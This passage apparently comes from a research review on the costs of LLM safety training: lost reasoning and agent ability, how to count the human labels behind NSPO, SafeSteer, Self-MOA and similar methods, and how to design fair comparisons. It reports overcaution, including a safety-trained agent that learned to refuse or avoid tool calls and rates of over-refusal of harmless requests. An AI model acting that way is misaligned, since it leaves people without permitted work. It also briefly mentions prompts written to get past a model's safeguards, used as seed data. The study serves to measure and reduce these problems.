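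Later work has tried several ways to reduce this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also describes an earlier finding that safety examples with shorter chains of thought give a better balance between safety and reasoning. The length of the model's reasoning after such training is also worth measuring, because a model that has learned to think briefly may do as well as before on easy problems but worse on those that need many steps.

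Another approach is to train the model on text that resembles its own. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model is instructed to refuse harmful prompts and writes its own reasoning about them. It answers harmless prompts normally, then trains on both sets of answers. The alternative, used for STAR-1 among others, is to copy reasoning from a larger model, but this may shift the student away from the style in which it learned to solve problems. *ThinkSafe* reports a good balance between safety and reasoning on Qwen3 models and on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

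Wang and colleagues instead keep the safety rules outside the model, which can look up any of 107 rules when a request seems to need them. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,500 examples, then used reinforcement learning, adjusted to stop it from consulting the rules every time. The 14-billion-parameter version refused 5.8% of harmless requests, compared with 28.4% for an untrained model with the same lookup tool, and was slightly safer. Its average over five reasoning tests fell from 84.9% to 83.0%, and the smaller models lost 1.1 and 2.5 points. The researchers conclude that learning to reason about safety did not improve reasoning in general. In an ablation, models trained with the rules written into their chains of thought reasoned worse, which supports keeping the rules separate.

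### Long agent tasks

Most of these benchmarks test single answers, but an agent has to make many correct decisions in a row. Suppose safety training reduces an agent's chance of getting each step right from 98% to 96%. If one mistake ruins the task and the steps are independent, success on a 20-step task falls from 67% to 44%. A two-point loss, too small to detect with HumanEval, would therefore reduce the number of tasks the agent completes by a third.

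*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured an even larger loss in Qwen3-4B after training on AgentAlign, a safety dataset for agents. Success on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software tools correctly, fell from 64% to 17%. The score on API-Bank, another test of tool use, fell from 86% to 65%. The trained model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls.

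AgentAlign was designed to prevent this. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) explains that AgentAlign's data combines refusals of harmful tasks with complete examples of harmless ones that need several tool calls. The original AgentAlign paper reported almost no loss of ability, but it tested the model on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark designed mainly to measure whether agents carry out harmful requests. BFCL and API-Bank are harder because the agent must make the right calls in the right order, and the tests check the results against the correct final state. More recent methods, including FATE and RUBAS, score the whole sequence of an agent's actions for both safety and usefulness, so an agent gains nothing by avoiding its tools.

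## Counting the human labels a method depends on

The headline figures for low-label methods measure different things. NSPO's 40% is a share of a dataset, SafeSteer's 100 is a number of harmful prompts, Self-MOA's elevenfold saving is a ratio of preference pairs, and the 2,400 examples in Less is Safer are prompts with answers. None of these is a count of human labels, and each leaves out the work people did on the models and datasets the method uses. The table below lists what a full record would contain.

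| Human input | What to record | When a developer pays again |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | Judgements and texts collected for this result, by type | Every run |
| Seed data | Existing prompts, answers or tags that the method starts from | New policy, language or harm |
| Written rules | Policies, guidelines and instructions to models | New policy |
| Guard or reward models | Labels that trained them | New version of the model |
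| Teacher models | Labels behind any model that writes or labels training text | New version of the model |
| Starting checkpoint | Safety training it already has | New checkpoint |
| Tuning data | Labelled examples used to choose settings | Most runs |
| Evaluation labels | Human checks of the result, and labels that trained an automatic judge | Every run, for the human checks |

The record should list each type of label separately and include quality checks, which dataset sizes leave out. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report that a team of eight inspected 10% of the labelled data and researchers then inspected another 5% to 10%. People therefore made roughly 15% to 20% more judgements than the dataset contains, not counting work on batches that failed inspection and went back to the annotators.

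### The labels inside Llama Guard

NSPO and Self-MOA both get their safety scores from versions of Llama Guard, so the labels used to train it affect every update. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) disclose the training data for the first version. They took the opening prompts of conversations people had written for an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model answer them, sometimes complying and sometimes refusing. Meta's in-house red team then gave each of 13,997 prompt-answer pairs four labels: a safe-or-unsafe tag and a harm category for the prompt, and the same for the answer.

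27,994 separate judgements is a fairer count than the 55,988 labels you get by counting categories and tags separately, because "safe" is one of the categories and so the category determines the tag. About 10,500 of the pairs were used for training and the rest for evaluation. Some categories had few examples, such as suicide and self-harm, with only 89 prompts and 96 answers.

Meta has not disclosed the corresponding numbers for later versions. Self-MOA uses Llama Guard 3 8B, whose model card lists the original English data plus "additional human and synthetically generated data". The number of harm categories rose from 6 to 14, and the card does not state whether people relabelled the old examples.

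NSPO uses Llama Guard 4. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card lists training data from two earlier guards, plus new multi-image examples and multilingual text, some of it produced by expert human annotators and some translated from English. One of the earlier guards handles images, and Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* page describes its data as a mixture of human-made and synthetic material. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page gives the labelling method as "Human", also without the number of labels. The original 10,500 training pairs are therefore only a rough minimum for the later guards, and the true figure could be many times larger.

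### Incremental and total cost

A developer who downloads Llama Guard pays for none of these labels. Whether they belong in the cost of a method depends on which of two costs is meant:

incremental cost = new labels + tuning labels + human checks of the result

total cost = incremental cost + all labels behind the datasets and models used

A developer who already has the guard and the checkpoint can use the incremental label count to estimate how much human work the next model will need. Someone who has neither, for example because no guard covers their language, needs the total label count. Readers also need the total to see whether a method reduces the human judgement needed for safety training or instead relies on judgements made earlier.

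Suppose a developer uses the original Llama Guard to provide the reward signal for training a new model, then has people check 400 of the new model's answers. The incremental count is 400 human judgements. The total is about 21,400, counting two judgements for each of the guard's 10,500 training pairs. If 50 models share the guard and each has 400 answers checked, the average is 820 judgements per model, of which 420 come from the guard. The average can be a useful compromise between the incremental and total counts, but it depends on how many projects share the guard, which is rarely known.

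### NSPO's human-annotated data

Niu and colleagues write that NSPO needs only 40% of the "human-annotated safety data" in PKU-SafeRLHF. The dataset contains human safety tags and preferences, but NSPO uses only its prompts. Llama Guard 4 scores new answers that the model generates during training. Reversing every safety tag and preference in the 11,000 training examples would teach a DPO baseline trained on the tags to prefer harmful answers, but it would not change NSPO's training. Reversing the labels that trained Llama Guard 4, however, would make NSPO reward harmful answers.

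NSPO therefore uses none of the human judgements in PKU-SafeRLHF. The 40% claim overstates its use of them and leaves out the human labels used to train the guard model. It would be more accurate to say that NSPO uses about 11,000 prompts from a human-annotated dataset and a guard model trained on an undisclosed number of human labels.

Some of the prompts are human input too. In the full PKU-SafeRLHF release, models generated 77.6% of the prompts. If the smaller version that Niu and colleagues used had the same mixture, about 2,500 of the 11,000 would have come from elsewhere. This estimate is rough because the mixture may differ and the same prompt can appear in several examples.

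### SafeSteer's 100 prompts

SafeSteer uses the human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF only to filter prompts. Li and colleagues drew its 100 prompts at random from the dataset's unsafe subset, which exists because annotators had labeled the answers. A developer without the dataset could easily collect 100 harmful prompts by hand, so the method depends only slightly on these labels.

SafeSteer used 420 prompts in total, made up of 100 prompts plus the 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction. Li and colleagues describe the 100 as less than 1% of what earlier methods needed, which is true relative to NSPO's 11,000 safety prompts. NSPO used about 12,000 prompts when its supporting data is also counted, so SafeSteer's total is about 3.5% of NSPO's, which is still a large reduction.

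The starting checkpoint matters far more, since SafeSteer builds on the model's earlier safety training. According to Yasunaga and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of SafeSteer's four starting models, relied on millions of human annotations. That figure covers all of the model's post-training, and the share devoted to safety is not public.

### Self-MOA's seeds and evaluators

Saha and colleagues describe Self-MOA as building preference data "without human annotation", which is fair for the preference pairs, since automatic evaluators score them. But the loop starts with 12,400 harmful prompts from seven existing sources, 10,000 sentence pairs that teach a helper model to vary a prompt, and 300 pairs that teach another helper model to disguise a prompt's purpose. People wrote the 300 disguised prompts by hand, and each one had got past GPT-4o mini's defences.

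These 22,700 items are not preference labels, so adding them to the number of generated pairs would combine counts of different things. However, the loop needs this much material before it can run. It also depends on its two scorers, Llama Guard 3 and UltraLM. UltraLM comes from a project on AI feedback, so any human labels influenced it indirectly, through another model's judgements.

The human labels inherited from the starting checkpoints are harder to count. Before the experiment, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned their four instruction-tuned models on 15,582 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails to remove their safety training. This step created a baseline for the study and is not part of the method, but it does not justify counting the inherited labels as zero. The one-example repairs described earlier suggest that models keep much of their knowledge of what to refuse even after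 harmful fine-tuning, so Self-MOA may have partly restored old behaviour. Starting from base models would have avoided this uncertainty.

The human evaluation was small by comparison. It covered 360 answers with two ratings each, 720 in total. At the two to five minutes per prompt suggested in the instructions, the rating would take four to ten hours altogether.

### Less is Safer and the completed record

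Less is Safer reduces the number of examples, but this saves almost no human annotation. Li and colleagues selected its prompts from two collections that models had generated, including 1,200 of the 19,000 in TRIDENT-Edge. Using fewer examples does save computation. Fine-tuning took 0.99 GPU-hours, compared with 11.5 for TRIDENT, although these figures exclude the work of selecting and rewriting the prompts.

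This method depends less on its starting models than the other three do, because neither model had been through a separate safety stage. More of the human input comes indirectly, through Gemini 3.0 Flash, which rewrote the harmless prompts, judged them and wrote the answers.

| Human input | NSPO | SafeSteer | Self-MOA | Less is Safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training labels | None | None | None for the preference pairs | None |
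| Seed data | About 11,000 prompts; 1,000 general examples | 100 harmful prompts; 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions | 12,400 prompts; 10,000 expansion pairs; 300 hand-written disguises | 2,400 prompts from two machine-generated collections |
| Written rules | Llama Guard 4's policy | None used directly | Llama Guard 3's policy | Instructions for Gemini; Qwen3Guard's policy |
| Guard or reward models in training | Llama Guard 4, number undisclosed | None | Llama Guard 3, number undisclosed; UltraLM | Qwen3Guard, used to filter prompts |
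| Teacher models | None | The starting model, steered | Helper models trained on the seed pairs | Gemini 3.0 Flash; the models behind TRIDENT |
| Starting checkpoint | Two instruction-tuned models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four instruction-tuned models, after harmful fine-tuning | One base model; one trained on general instructions |
| Tuning | Cut-offs and sample sizes compared on benchmarks | Learning rate set separately for each model family | Thresholds mostly from an earlier study; 10% validation splits | Learning rate partly chosen to show differences between datasets |
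| Evaluation | GPT-4; SORRY-Bench's classifier | Llama Guard 4; SORRY-Bench's classifier | 720 human ratings; automatic scorers | 200 prompts checked by a reviewer; automatic judges |

The first row supports the claim that these methods need little new annotation. The rows for guards, teachers and checkpoints contain most of the inherited human work, and almost none of it has a published count. SORRY-Bench's classifier, which is used to evaluate two of the four methods, was also trained on human judgements, but here those judgements affect the methods' measured results rather than their training.

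### Changing the denominator

A correct count can still produce very different percentages, depending on the total it is divided by. Niu and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF as having about 27,000 training evaluations, Saha and colleagues give about 70,000 datapoints, and Ji and colleagues report 166,800 preference records for the full release. These totals refer to different versions or units of the data. The next table divides the same two numerators by each of these three totals and by two other counts from the full release.

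| Denominator | Size | NSPO's 11,000 | SafeSteer's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training evaluations (Niu and colleagues) | 27,000 | 41% | 0.37% |
| Prompts in the full release | 44,600 | 25% | 0.22% |
| Datapoints (Saha and colleagues) | 70,000 | 16% | 0.14% |
| Preference records in the full release | 166,800 | 6.6% | 0.06% |
| Question-answer pairs with a safety tag | 265,000 | 4.2% | 0.04% |

Only the first row gives NSPO's share of the dataset version it used. The other rows show the share a reader would calculate with a denominator from another paper. Much of the difference comes from whether the denominator counts prompts, answers or preference records, since the full release averages about six tagged answers and between three and four preference records per prompt.

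None of these denominators is a count of human judgements. Some preference records contain one comparison and others two, so the full release has between 166,800 and 333,600 comparisons, plus 265,000 safety tags. Together these make roughly 430,000 to 600,000 judgements, not counting harm categories, severity grades and inspections. Annotators also saw GPT-4's recommended labels, so even this human-labelled dataset relied partly on a teacher model.

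Self-MOA's ratio is equally sensitive to the size of the comparison dataset. A saving of 6 to 11 times relative to 70,000 implies about 6,400 to 11,700 generated pairs. The same pairs would be a saving of 2.3 to 4.2 times relative to the 27,000-item version, and 14 to 26 times relative to 166,800 records. Saha and colleagues also state that the method cuts alignment costs by 8 to 14 times. This matches 70,000 divided by 5,000 to 8,000 pairs (1,000 for each of the five to eight training stages), so it is probably another ratio of examples rather than a measured price.

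A percentage of labels saved should come with the absolute number, the unit and the exact release of the dataset. For example, one description of BeaverTails gives its size as 30,207 question-answer pairs, while the list of datasets that accompanies Less is Safer gives 334,000.

### Whether shared resources should count

There is a good case for leaving out labels that someone else has already paid for. A developer cannot recover that money by choosing another method, and counting all of a guard's labels for every project that uses it would count the same labels many times. If a thousand projects shared the original Llama Guard's 21,000 training judgements, each would account for 21. Existing guards can also adapt to some new policies with few examples. Inan and colleagues put two to four examples per harm category into the guard's prompt, which would mean 28 to 56 examples for 14 categories.

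But PKU-SafeRLHF is also a shared resource that someone else has paid for. If labels from such resources don't count, then none of the 27,000 items count, and using only 40% of them saves no annotation. If they do count, so do the labels used to train Llama Guard. Counting the labels in a baseline's dataset but not those behind the new method's guard is inconsistent and favours the new method.

A shared guard may also fail to cover what a developer needs. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test data, Ji and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard recognised 59% of unsafe question-answer pairs, while a guard trained on the dataset's own labels recognised 94%. Some of that gap reflects different definitions of harm, and a developer whose policy differs from the shared guard's would face the same problem. Llama Guard 2 reached 87% on the same test, so a better general guard can close much of the gap.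 But keeping a guard up to date can require more human work, as Meta's new multilingual data for Llama Guard 4 shows.

Methods that share a checkpoint and a guard can be compared by counting only the new human labels each one needs, because the labels behind the shared models are the same. If one method uses a guard and another uses a labelled dataset, the comparison should count both the labels used to train the guard and those in the dataset. Testing a claim that safety training can do without human supervision requires the total number of human labels, including those behind the checkpoint and the guard. Outsiders cannot calculate that total for Llama Guard 4 or most instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the evidence from NSPO, SafeSteer and Self-MOA supports only the claim that these methods needed few or no new human labels for training.

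## Comparisons that test a claimed saving

To find out whether a method saves human labels, a developer has to compare it with another method at the same standard. The saving is

S = 1 − n_new / n_reference

Each n is the smallest number of human labels with which that method produces a single model that reaches a safety target and stays within set limits on over-refusal and loss of general ability. Both counts must include the same kinds of label. Otherwise, a method that takes its judgements from a guard model has n_new = 0 and a saving of 100%, however many human labels were used to train the guard. S is negative if the new method needs more labels than the reference, and undefined if either method never reaches the target.

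### Two learning curves

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 human labels and the target is an ASR of at most 5%. The table shows the ASR of a new method and of two possible reference methods. All the models stay within the other limits.

| Human labels | New method | Slow reference | Fast reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 17% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
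| 7,000 | 4.9% | 7% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 5% | 4.8% |

The new method reaches the target with 4,000 labels, or 40% of the data. Against the slow reference, S is 1 − 4,000/10,000, or 60%. The fast reference also levels off at 40% of the data, so S is 1 − 4,000/4,000, or zero, and the new method saves no labels. Training the reference only on the full dataset would hardly distinguish the two cases, because the reference would score 5% in one and 4.8% in the other.

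Only a full learning curve for both methods prevents this mistake, and most claims in this field lack the curve for the comparison method. NSPO's 40% figure lacks it because the competing methods were trained only on the full dataset. Saha and colleagues plot Self-MOA's safety after every training stage, but they show the human-supervised comparison as a horizontal line, taken from one model trained on about 70,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues report that RLTHF matches full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the labels, but their fully human arm used only the complete set. If a random 30% of the human labels had done as well as all of them, the saving at 6% would be 80% instead of 94%.

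The saving also depends on the target. With a target of 12%, the new method needs 1,000 labels and the slow reference 4,000, so S rises from 60% to 75%. Researchers should therefore fix the target before they see the curves. Wide gaps between the tested sizes also make S uncertain. At the original target, the new method and the fast reference both miss the target with 2,000 labels and meet it with 4,000, so either could need any number in between, and S could be anywhere from about −100% to 50%. More training runs with between 2,000 and 4,000 labels would narrow the range.

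### Equal size, tuning and computation

A random subset of equal size shows what any sample of that size would achieve. Without this baseline, a saving may be attributed to the selection method when the full dataset was simply larger than necessary, as TRIDENT-Edge seems to have been in the Less is Safer experiments. In the SafeSteer comparison, Li and colleagues trained their own method on 100 random prompts, NSPO on 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF and the other methods on all of it. The result shows that SafeSteer can work with 100 prompts, but not whether the methods it was compared with could too.

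Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose measured ASR varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers try five settings for the new method and one for the reference, the best of the five will look about 1.2 points better on average. Each method therefore needs the same number of tuning trials, and any human labels used to choose the settings should count toward n.

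A method can also make up for having fewer labels by using more computation. *Phantom Gains* compares two ways of training a model on mathematics solutions, one that uses the model's own majority answers and one that uses a stronger teacher. In their usual forms, the first kept 50 examples per round and the second kept 247. Xu and colleagues removed this difference by drawing problems for both from the same stream and keeping about 250 solutions for each. A safety study can similarly give the reference method extra passes over its data, or more sampled answers, until the GPU-hours match. If the new method does better only when it has more computation, its saving in labels depends on that extra computation.

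### Old and new data, old and new algorithms

Many methods change the training data and the algorithm together. Running the old algorithm on the new data, and the new algorithm on the old data, shows which change helped. Here are imaginary ASRs with 1,000 labels in every case:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 12% | 6% |
| New algorithm | 11% | 5% |

A paper that reported only the 12% and the 5% might attribute the whole seven-point improvement to its algorithm, although the algorithm contributes one point and the data six. The two effects may not simply add. For example, a new loss function may work only on data made for it, which the crossed runs would also show.

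Saha and colleagues ran half of this test by using the same preference algorithm on Self-MOA's generated pairs and on the human-supervised ones. The algorithm therefore cannot explain any difference in results, but the size of the datasets still can. In their study of orthogonal gradient projection, Sun and colleagues instead used the same safety data for every training method, including one that merges the weights from before and after training.

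### No new labels

A method may succeed with few human labels because the task needed none. The control is to run the same procedure without the human labels. RLTHF does well on this test when measured by preference accuracy. On HH-RLHF, accuracy was 75.7% after five rounds without human corrections, compared with 87.7% with them. On Reddit summaries, it was 75.2% without corrections and 83.7% with them.

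Among the models trained on the summary labels, however, the one trained only on GPT-4o's labels beat its starting model 59.2% of the time. The win rate was 59.4% with the original human labels and 60.2% with the cleaned ones. A target of 59% would therefore have required no human labels.

For safety, the controls without labels should include a plain instruction to behave safely. Li and colleagues tested a two-sentence system prompt that tells the model never to produce harmful content, as a possible teacher for SafeSteer. The next table compares the prompt's average ASR over seven tests with that of the trained models.

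| Model | Starting model | Safety prompt, no training | SafeSteer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.74% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 4.46% | 1.48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 2.44% | 4.06% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 0.69% | 3.54% |

On three of the four models, the prompt alone lowered ASR more than the training did. The prompt may also have caused more over-refusal, which a fair comparison would have to measure. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the prompt out. Even so, a developer who controls the system prompt would want to know that a two-sentence prompt can lower ASR this much.

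### Repeated runs, leaked prompts and the judge

Results from a small training set depend heavily on which examples are in it, so one lucky draw can make a method look more efficient than it is. In the one-example repairs, one model's ASR ranged from 0.3% or less to 16.4%, depending on which refusal was used. Training seeds add further variation, and it is best to change the seed with each draw. Suppose ASR has a standard deviation of 3 points between draws and 2 points between seeds. Three seeds on one draw give an average with a standard error of √(3² + 2²/3), or 3.2 points. Three draws with a different seed each take the same number of runs and reduce the standard error to √((3² + 2²)/3), or 2.1 points.

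The *Phantom Gains* audit shows that too few seeds can mislead. A large comparison with one seed found no significant difference between two self-training methods (p = 0.41). Pooling the results with two more seeds gave p = 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues declined to count this as a finding. One method gained more problems than it lost with one seed but did the reverse with the other two, so three seeds could not establish how it usually behaves.

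According to the same study, researchers usually evaluate the starting checkpoint once for every arm, so an experiment with several arms already includes repeated measurements of an unchanged model. The differences between these measurements show how much change to expect from noise. A few repeats may not be enough, though. For one of the audit's statistics, noise estimates from sets of four repeats ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.

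Copies of test prompts in the training data can make memorisation look like efficient learning. Xu and colleagues compared problem identifiers and normalised text to confirm that their training and test problems did not overlap. Such checks catch exact copies, but harmful requests also circulate reworded, so a safety study should search for near-copies by similarity of wording and meaning. The search has to include seed data. For instance, Self-MOA's attack prompts come partly from HarmfulQA, so HarmfulQA would be a poor test of a model trained with Self-MOA. Saha and colleagues did not test on HarmfulQA, but the NSPO and SafeSteer papers both do.

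The final judge should also be independent of the labeller. The RLTHF team judged with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of AlpacaEval's usual GPT-4 because GPT models had supplied the AI labels.

### The starting checkpoint

Every arm has to start from the same checkpoint, and the safety training already in that checkpoint limits the conclusions the result can support. If a released chat model starts with an ASR of 4%, for example, it meets a 5% target without any new labels.

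Saha and colleagues first used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from their four chat models, with LoRA to preserve other abilities. Average scores on four general tests rose by about one point, although Gemma 2 lost 2.5 points on MMLU. Self-MOA and the comparison method both started from the resulting models, so the comparison isolates what each method's data added from the refusals that the original developers had trained in.

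A reset model may keep some of its old safety training, because a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm. The linear probes and one-example repairs suggest this. The remaining training can make every method's learning curve level off early. A comparison with a large fixed dataset then exaggerates the saving, because the reference method never needed most of that dataset. One way to check is to train a reset model and a pretrained model on the same few refusals. If the reset model recovers much faster, it has probably kept some of its old safety training.

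Starting from a model that has only been pretrained avoids inherited post-training, but the model must first learn instruction-following from examples that contain no refusals. It will already have seen some refusals and chatbot conversations in web text. Some methods, including SafeSteer, can't start from such a model.

Testing whether a method can teach refusal with few labels requires a pretrained model, while testing whether it improves existing products requires a released chat model. A reset model, whose safety training has been removed, puts two methods on equal terms, but the result may not apply to either kind of model. Saha and colleagues warn that Self-MOA may perform differently on models that still have their safety training.

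### NSPO in a second evaluation

SafeSteer's comparison methods include NSPO, which gives an outside test of the results Niu and colleagues reported. Both papers use the same seven safety tests. The table gives the average ASR before and after NSPO training. The re-evaluation used temperature 0.

| Model | Original: before | Original: after | Re-evaluation: before | Re-evaluation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
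| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.59% | 4.68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7% | 3.1% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | – | 5.26% | 5.35% |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | 2.87% | 1.18% |

The large gains on the two original models disappeared, while Qwen3-4B improved. Based on the re-evaluation's figures, NSPO with 40% of the data would not reach an average ASR of 3% on either original model. It therefore has no measured n_new at that target, and no saving can be calculated.

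The two papers used different judges on six of the tests, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Niu and colleagues used GPT-4, while Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 also supplied NSPO's training reward, so any bias it has should exaggerate NSPO's improvement. On the seventh test, SORRY-Bench, both papers used the same specialised classifier. Niu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B went from 41.9% to 19.5% after training, while Li and colleagues report 19.3% to 19.5%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures are 34.2% to 16.8% and 17.3% to 17.5%. The results for the trained models are nearly the same in both papers, but Niu and colleagues' figures for the untrained models are about twice as high. SORRY-Bench accounts for 43% of Qwen's average improvement in the original paper and 54% of Llama's.

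Evaluation settings can produce a gap of that size. Li and colleagues' safety prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's score on SORRY-Bench from 17.3% to 4.6% without training. A different system prompt, chat template or answer length could have raised the starting models' scores in the original paper. If the trained models were evaluated with different settings from the starting models, some of the reported gain would come from the settings. This is a conjecture, but easy to test.

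Random variation in the sampled answers looks too small to explain the gap. Niu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.9 and 3.6 points for the two starting models on SORRY-Bench. Li and colleagues also ran their tests at temperature 1.0, where the starting Qwen2.5-7B averaged 4.40%, close to its 4.59% at temperature 0. Their NSPO results for this model are weaker evidence because six of the seven scores are identical to two decimal places at both temperatures. That would be surprising for averages over three sampled runs, so both tables may be based on the same answers. An unlucky training run could also explain the gap, and only repeated training can rule that out.

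The re-implementation may also have changed the weights very little. General ability hardly changed either, with Qwen2.5-7B's average going from 68.90 to 68.86. A low learning rate, an overly strict projection or rounding could have kept the weight changes small. Niu and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.000001 and a 16-bit number format, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. Smaller updates can be lost to rounding unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights. However, the re-implementation did work on Qwen3-4B.

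The starting models still had room to improve, since BFPO lowered the average ASR of both in the same re-evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B's to 3.75%. W-DOOR's results also changed, as NSPO's did. W-DOOR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 10.7% to 3.8% in the original paper but raised it from 4.6% to 8.9% in the re-evaluation. This suggests that a difference in training or evaluation affects several methods.

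*PolicyAlign* (2026) reports another comparison, between NSPO and a baseline called GRPO+Policy on Qwen2.5-7B. NSPO averaged 8.15% over four safety tests, and the baseline 7.50%. Their general-ability averages were 43.58 and 43.62, although NSPO scored slightly better on XSTest, the over-refusal test. NSPO's projection therefore gave no visible advantage over the baseline in retained ability. The tests differ from those in the other two papers, so these results can't show which of those papers is right.

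The least compute-intensive way to separate the explanations needs no training. Both judges can score the same stored answers, which isolates the effect of the judge. Next, the starting model and both groups' trained models can be tested in both evaluation setups. If the original group's model improves in both setups and the other group's in neither, the difference lies in training. If both trained models improve in one setup and neither improves in the other, the difference lies in the evaluation. Rerunning the original training code with several seeds would then separate bad luck from a faulty re-implementation, and the size of the weight change would show whether the projection had blocked the updates.

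### A minimum experiment

A small laboratory can test a claimed saving in human labels with one model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and an existing human-labelled dataset. Suppose the new method chooses which examples people should label and trains on them with a new algorithm. The laboratory hides the dataset's labels and reveals to each method only the ones it requests. It starts from a pretrained model that has been fine-tuned on general instruction data without refusals, and removes near-copies of the test prompts from all training and seed data.

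| Arm | Algorithm | Examples | Human labels | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint, with and without a safety prompt | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| AI labels only | Old | 4,000 random | 0 | 3 |
| Reference | Old | Random | 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 15 |
| New method | New | Selected | The same five sizes | 15 |
| Old algorithm, new data | Old | Selected | 1,000 | 3 |
| New algorithm, old data | New | Random | 1,000 | 3 |

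Each of the three runs at a given size uses a new draw of the data and a new seed. Both algorithms get the same number of trial settings and the same computation. At the fine-tuning speed reported for Less is Safer, the 39 runs would take about 27 GPU-hours, excluding tuning and evaluation. Preference training would take longer.

The tests need about 1,000 harmful prompts, some of them disguised, and about 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They also need enough questions on mathematics, code and instruction following. A judge that played no part in training scores the answers. People then check a random sample of answers from the starting checkpoint, the reference and the new method.

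Before training, the laboratory sets its limits, for example an ASR of at most 5%, over-refusal of at most 10% and a loss of at most two points on each ability test. It also names a number of labels N, here 1,000. It claims a saving of more than half only if

- the new method meets every limit in all three runs with N labels, and
- the reference misses at least one limit in all three runs with 2N labels, and in all three runs at every smaller size.

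Then n_new is at most N and n_reference is more than 2N, so S is above 50%. The smaller sizes matter because more safety data can increase over-refusal, so a reference that fails with 2,000 labels might pass with 500. If each run had a 50% chance of passing, the probability that the new method would pass all three runs and the reference would fail all three at 2N would be 1 in 64.

If the reference passes all three runs with N labels or fewer, the experiment shows no saving at this standard. Any other mixture of passes and failures is inconclusive, and the experiment needs more runs or intermediate sizes. When the rule supports a saving, the crossed arms show where it comes from. If the old algorithm also passes with the selected data, the new algorithm was unnecessary. If the AI-labelled arm or the safety prompt meets every limit, the task needed no new human labels, and the laboratory has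 to drop the claim or repeat the experiment with a stricter target.
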